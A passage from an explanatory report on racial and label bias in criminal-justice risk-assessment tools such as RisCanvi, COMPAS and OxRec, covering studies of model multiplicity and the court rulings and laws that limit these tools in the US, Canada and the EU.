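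To support the claim that racial groups offend at equal rates, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research in which racial differences in violent crime disappeared after adjustment for neighbourhood and economic conditions. Such research can show that race itself does not make people violent, but not that the groups who come before a court offend at equal rates, because the defendants' circumstances are not equal. Mayson likewise argues that where crime rates differ by race, the difference reflects segregation and poverty rather than any innate tendency, but that an accurate prediction will still reproduce it.

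The argument therefore weakens the case against constraints on tools that predict any rearrest. It affects the estimates by Corbett-Davies and colleagues much less, because they already use violent rearrests. Even if the number of white reoffenders who escaped arrest were known, a constraint could not identify them. It can make the totals for each group more realistic without making any individual's score more accurate.

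### When equally accurate models disagree

A constraint may reduce accuracy only slightly if many different formulas predict about equally well, because developers can then choose the one with the smallest gaps between groups. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested this on RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Castillo (2026) announced the work under the heading "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk".

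RisCanvi predicts whether a released prisoner will commit a crime within five years and return to prison to serve a sentence for it. Singh and Castillo wrote a program that used prison records to determine this outcome for 17,542 releases. They built simple scoring systems in which each fact adds a whole number of points. No sign of progress, such as more education, could raise a person's score. They searched the systems whose error was within one percentage point of the best system's for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups, and kept 78.

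The 78 models assigned quite different points to the same facts but usually made the same predictions. Two models picked at random made the same prediction for a randomly chosen person 91% of the time. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people in the test. Most of the differences were in predictions for people close to the cut-off.

The models could have agreed much less often. If r out of K models are wrong about someone, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person, so total disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly across people. With 78 models that are each wrong about 30% of people, the average agreement could be as low as 57%. The high agreement in Catalonia means that the models mostly made the same mistakes, so it is not evidence that they were right.

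When the models disagree about a person, the label depends on which model the prison happens to choose. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score from any of the 78 models, so that someone is labelled high risk only if all of them agree. They defend this with the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Because prisoners cannot see the alternative models, the rule works like an automatic appeal.

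They tested the rule on 1,881 people released in 2019, and compared it with single models chosen for accuracy alone.

| | Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | Reoffenders labelled low risk | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 5% | 84% | 72% |
| Single new model (average of ten) | 43% | 17% | 65% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 28% | 31% | 71% |

Compared with a single new model, the rule would have wrongly labeled about 200 fewer people high risk and missed about 75 more reoffenders. False positive rates differed by at most half a percentage point between any two groups.

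Part of this improvement may have little to do with combining models. The training data contained a much larger share of reoffenders than the test group, so a single model was likely to label too many people high risk. Any change that made the high-risk label harder to get would have helped. Singh and Castillo compared their rule with averaging the models, choosing one at random and taking the highest score. Those comparisons don't show whether a single model with a stricter cut-off would do just as well.

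The study's groups were based on age, sex and nationality, so its results are not evidence about race or income. The outcome also depends on convictions, and so still partly on whom the police catch. But the rule does offer a way to reduce harm from arbitrary labels without using anyone's race.

### Should courts predict at all?

Mayson thinks that most of these remedies miss the real problem. She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past: if one group had more arrests in the past, any accurate method will predict more arrests for it in the future. Adjusting the results to look equal distorts that reflection, and without knowing the true rates of offending, nobody can tell whether the adjusted predictions are closer to reality. Returning the decision to judges does not help either, because judges also learn from an unequal past, and their predictions reflect it less clearly.

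The evidence partly supports her. Judges' decisions also show racial gaps, but these may differ in size from a formula's. Rambachan and Roth's work on bias reversal showed that past bias against a group does not always raise that group's scores.

She proposes that courts first decide which risk matters, and for her that is serious crime. If the data cannot measure that risk without racial distortion, she argues, the state should not use it to justify detention, and should not predict "any arrest" instead just because those data are plentiful. Where the data are good enough, she wants officials to respond to high risk with support instead of restraint whenever they can, so that a higher score would bring a disadvantaged group more help.

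A risk score does not show what would lower a person's risk, however, so support requires a different kind of prediction. Singh and Castillo argue that rehabilitation should rely on models designed to find the programmes most likely to reduce that risk, rather than on RisCanvi.

Scores are also hard to keep out of decisions about punishment. Singh and Castillo cite press reports from Catalonia that prosecutors opposed parole by pointing to prisoners' original high RisCanvi scores, even though evaluation teams had lowered the ratings and explained why.

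Others would abandon the tools. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say their results can support that position as well as the case for constraints. But judges would still have to make predictions as long as the law requires them to consider whether a defendant is dangerous. To end prediction, a legislature would have to change the grounds for detention, for example by basing release on the current charge alone. Courts would then jail some people who pose little risk and release others who pose a high risk. The charge would also still depend on whom the police arrested and what they chose to accuse that person of.

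## What limits do courts and laws set on these tools?

Most existing rules govern how officials use a risk score, including whether a defendant can see the formula, whether anyone has tested the tool, and whether a person makes the final decision. Few require anyone to check whether arrests fairly measure offending. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring this, but its main duties for these tools do not apply until December 2027, and lawyers disagree about which tools it covers.

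### The challenge to COMPAS in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned the rating when he refused probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

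In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that using his COMPAS score violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld his sentence but restricted how judges may use COMPAS.

Loomis's first complaint was that Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret, so he could not find out how it weighed his answers. The court replied that he could at least check the answers. His report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including one that gave 12 earlier arrests. But a correct count of arrests can still reflect heavy policing, and without the weights Loomis could not work out how much those arrests had raised his score.

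Loomis also objected to COMPAS's use of sex. He said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared each person with others of the same sex. The court accepted the use of sex because men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both. In ProPublica's Florida figures, the high-risk label was right less often for women than for men, which gives this reasoning some support.

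Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The Court found that the state's statistics did not justify the difference. But that ruling rested on the right to equal protection, and Loomis had made only a due process claim, so the Wisconsin court did not decide whether a tool that uses sex as a factor violates equal protection.

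#### What judges may do with the score

Under the ruling, judges may consider COMPAS scores when identifying low-risk people to keep out of prison, setting conditions of supervision, and assessing whether someone can live safely in the community, though the score must not decide that last question by itself. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence.

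These limits are hard to apply, because a judge who finds that a defendant cannot live safely in the community has largely decided to imprison him. Loomis lost partly because his judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Almost any judge could say this, and a defendant would struggle to disprove it.

The court also required written warnings in every presentence report that includes a COMPAS score:

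- The company has kept the weights secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring.
- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

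Loomis did not claim racial discrimination. The court cited ProPublica's analysis, published seven weeks earlier, and noted that Northpointe disputed it, but said it was in no position to evaluate the research. It therefore did not decide whether COMPAS's racial gap breaches the constitution. The warning about race alerts judges to a possible problem, but not to how large it is or what to do about it. None of the warnings mentions that arrests depend partly on policing.

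### Why equal protection law offers little help

The US Supreme Court reads the constitutional guarantee of equal protection mainly as a ban on intentional discrimination. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), it held that a higher failure rate among Black applicants was not enough reason to strike down a written test for police recruits. A challenger has to prove that officials adopted a rule at least partly because it would harm a racial group, not just that they knew it would.

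*McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) shows how hard it is to meet this test with statistics alone. A study of Georgia murder cases found that a death sentence was 4.3 times as likely when the victim was white, after adjusting for dozens of other facts. The Court assumed that the study was valid but still ruled against Warren McCleskey, because the study did not prove that anyone had discriminated in his own case. A defendant with evidence of unequal false positive rates would face the same difficulty, especially if the tool did not use race.

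Courts are much stricter about rules that mention race than about rules that don't. The government must show that a rule that mentions race serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, even if the rule is meant to help a disadvantaged group. In 2023 the Supreme Court applied this standard when it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Court condemned an expert's testimony that a defendant was more likely to be violent because he was Black.

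These rulings leave a court few options. Suppose a county finds that, among defendants who do not reoffend, its tool labels Black defendants high risk twice as often as white defendants. If the county does nothing, a Black defendant's constitutional challenge will probably fail, because the tool is neutral on its face. If it raises the cut-off for Black defendants, a white defendant can object that defendants with the same score are treated differently because of race, and would probably win. Hellman's proposal to use race only to decide which other facts count might have a better chance, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

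A defendant could instead challenge the enforcement that produced the records, but *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) shows how hard that is. All 24 crack cocaine cases that a federal defenders' office in Los Angeles had closed in 1991 involved Black defendants. The Supreme Court held that this did not entitle the defendants to see the prosecutors' files, because they had not shown that prosecutors declined to prosecute similar people of other races. Beckett's research in Seattle made that kind of comparison for police, but few cities have such research. Even a successful challenge would not automatically remove old arrests from a tool's data.

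Poor defendants have even less protection than racial minorities, because the Supreme Court reviews classifications by wealth less strictly than classifications by race. *Bearden v. Georgia* limits when courts can imprison people who are unable to pay a fine, but the Supreme Court has not applied that reasoning to risk scores.

### State laws on testing, disclosure and human decisions

Some states require courts or agencies to use risk tools. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted that Kentucky's sentencing judges had to consider risk assessments and that Ohio's prison department had to select a validated tool. Other laws set conditions on the tools, as these four examples show.

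| State law | Decisions covered | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Pretrial | The public can inspect the data behind a tool, defendants can see how it calculated their scores, and developers cannot plead trade secrecy |
| California, 2019 | Pretrial | Agencies must validate their tools at least every three years, check for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and publish the weights |
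| Illinois, in force since 2023 | Pretrial | A score cannot be the only basis for detention, and defence lawyers receive the scoring system and can challenge its validity |
| Virginia, 2025 | Bail to parole | A human must make the decision, and defendants can challenge an AI tool's recommendation |

Idaho's law would have addressed Loomis's complaint about secrecy if his case had concerned bail. Open data and weights also let outsiders recalculate scores without drug arrests, for example, which makes this kind of law useful against label bias.

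California's law deals with race most directly, but a validation study normally compares scores with new arrests or convictions. Fogliato and colleagues showed that a tool can look calibrated on those records even if it overstates one group's actual offending. An agency could therefore meet the law's requirement without examining how police made the arrests.

Requiring a human decision changes less than it seems to, because judges already made the final decisions in the courts that researchers have studied. Judges can correct a bad score, but they can also add bias. In Kentucky, racial gaps grew largely because some judges followed the tool more than others did.

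### Canada's duty to test tools on Indigenous prisoners

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, objected to five tools that Canada's prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada declared that the service had broken the law by relying on the tools without checking that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

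The decision is based on an ordinary statute, which requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The majority held that this duty covers risk scores. Two judges disagreed, arguing that it covers only factual records such as age and convictions.

Ewert only had to show that the service had good reason to doubt the tools and had done nothing, not that the tools were wrong. He first complained in April 2000, and the service admitted that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous people. It said it would get an outside opinion but never did. The court ruled that if the service wanted to keep using the tools, it had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and might then have to change or stop using them. This makes the government responsible for the research, whereas US equal protection law requires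 a defendant to prove discriminatory intent.

His constitutional equality claim failed for lack of evidence. His own expert could not say whether any cultural bias was large enough to make the tools unacceptable. The court therefore left open whether the tools overstate Indigenous people's risk.

Later research found that these tools differed in how well they predicted Indigenous men's reoffending. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* describes a study of 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white men convicted of sexual crimes. Static-99R, a revised version of one of the tools Ewert had challenged, predicted Indigenous men's rate of sexual reoffending well but ranked them by risk less accurately than it ranked white men (an AUC of 0.66 against 0.72). A related tool, Static-2002R, overestimated Indigenous men's reoffending, but its AUC for them came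 from only 101 people.

The prison service has also tested its Custody Rating Scale, which helps set a new prisoner's security level. The Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) reports that the scale has predictive validity across groups, including Indigenous men and women. A tool can have predictive validity for a group and still overstate that group's risk. Aileen Michel, who tried to bring a class action, alleges that the scale does this to Indigenous women. The Federal Court dismissed her case, but according to *Canadian Lawyer*, she won permission on appeal to amend the claim and apply one final time.

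*Ewert* is more relevant to biased records than *Loomis* because it requires officials to investigate credible doubts about accuracy. If a prisoner could show that police catch Indigenous offenders more often than others for the same conduct, the correctional service might have to investigate whether scores based on those records are accurate. The court did not address that possibility.

### What the EU's AI Act bans and requires

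Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling (the automated evaluation of personal facts) or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A criminal record seems to count as such a fact, so the ban does little about records that unequal policing has lengthened.

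The Dutch inspectorate's report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, applies these rules to OxRec. The inspectorate considers the tool lawful under the ban, even though it predicts crime from personal characteristics, because a probation worker makes the final assessment and also uses other information.

That reasoning depends on the worker's judgement being a real check, and the same report gives reasons to doubt that it is. A training podcast suggested that workers who disagreed with a low label could see whether the score was only a point or two below medium and adjust their professional judgement accordingly. For violent reoffending, researchers found that OxRec influenced the final judgement more than any other factor.

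AI tools that assess the risk of reoffending but fall outside the ban are "high-risk" systems under the Act. Their developers and users have duties on risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and data. The data rules matter most for label bias because they require developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to consider their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, such as the assumption that arrests can stand in for offending. But developers would still lack a record of who offended, and the Act sets no limit on how large the error may be.

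#### When the duties apply

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that they now start on 2 December 2027, with the requirements on risk management, data and human oversight unchanged. Raposo (2026), who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment only postponed the requirements.

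Public bodies have more time to make existing systems comply. The inspectorate's report, published before the amendment, gave 2 August 2030 as the deadline for most of the duties that apply to OxRec. The deadline might come sooner if OxRec is rebuilt, because under the original Act an older system loses its extra time if its design changes significantly. Dutch equality law already applies, and the inspectorate relied on it when objecting to the neighbourhood and income inputs. Unlike US equal protection law, it can require a public body to justify such inputs even if nobody intended to discriminate.

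### Does a published formula count as AI?

The Act covers OxRec only if OxRec is an AI system. The probation service said it was not, because the formula does not keep learning while in use. The inspectorate replied that such learning is optional, because under the legal definition an AI system *may* adapt after deployment. The definition does require inference, the ability to work out from inputs how to produce an output such as a prediction. In the inspectorate's view, OxRec meets this requirement because a computer derived its weights from past prisoners' records.

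Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), agree that a system need not keep learning to fall under the Act, and they find the argument about inference convincing at first sight. But they see room for a narrower reading. With a classical method such as Cox regression, people choose the inputs and the structure, and the computer only calculates the weights. A neural network can also find combinations that nobody specified, for example that young people with many convictions form a separate risk group.

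However, this difference does not give a clear boundary, because computer scientists usually call the simple method behind many spam filters machine learning, although it too only estimates weights within a fixed structure. Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that statistical and machine-learning algorithms do not differ in principle. The inspectorate relied heavily on European Commission guidelines that interpret inference broadly, but these are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

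They are less persuaded by the inspectorate's view that STATIC-99R and two related tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences are not AI because people devised their scoring rules. The tools also rest on statistical research, and the exception for human-made rules seems meant for simpler software, such as a database filter that finds every customer who bought a certain product. Some risk tools also work on paper, and the Act does not cover them in that form because they are not "machine-based".

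A broad definition could bring ordinary statistics in schools, banks and hospitals under the Act, while a narrow one could exclude formulas that affect a person's freedom, a use the Act lists as high-risk. Neither definition depends on whether a tool's records are biased. STATIC-99R counts earlier convictions and sexual-offence charges, so, like OxRec, it depends on whom the justice system caught. On the inspectorate's reading, the Act would require OxRec's developers, but not STATIC-99R's, to examine their data for bias.
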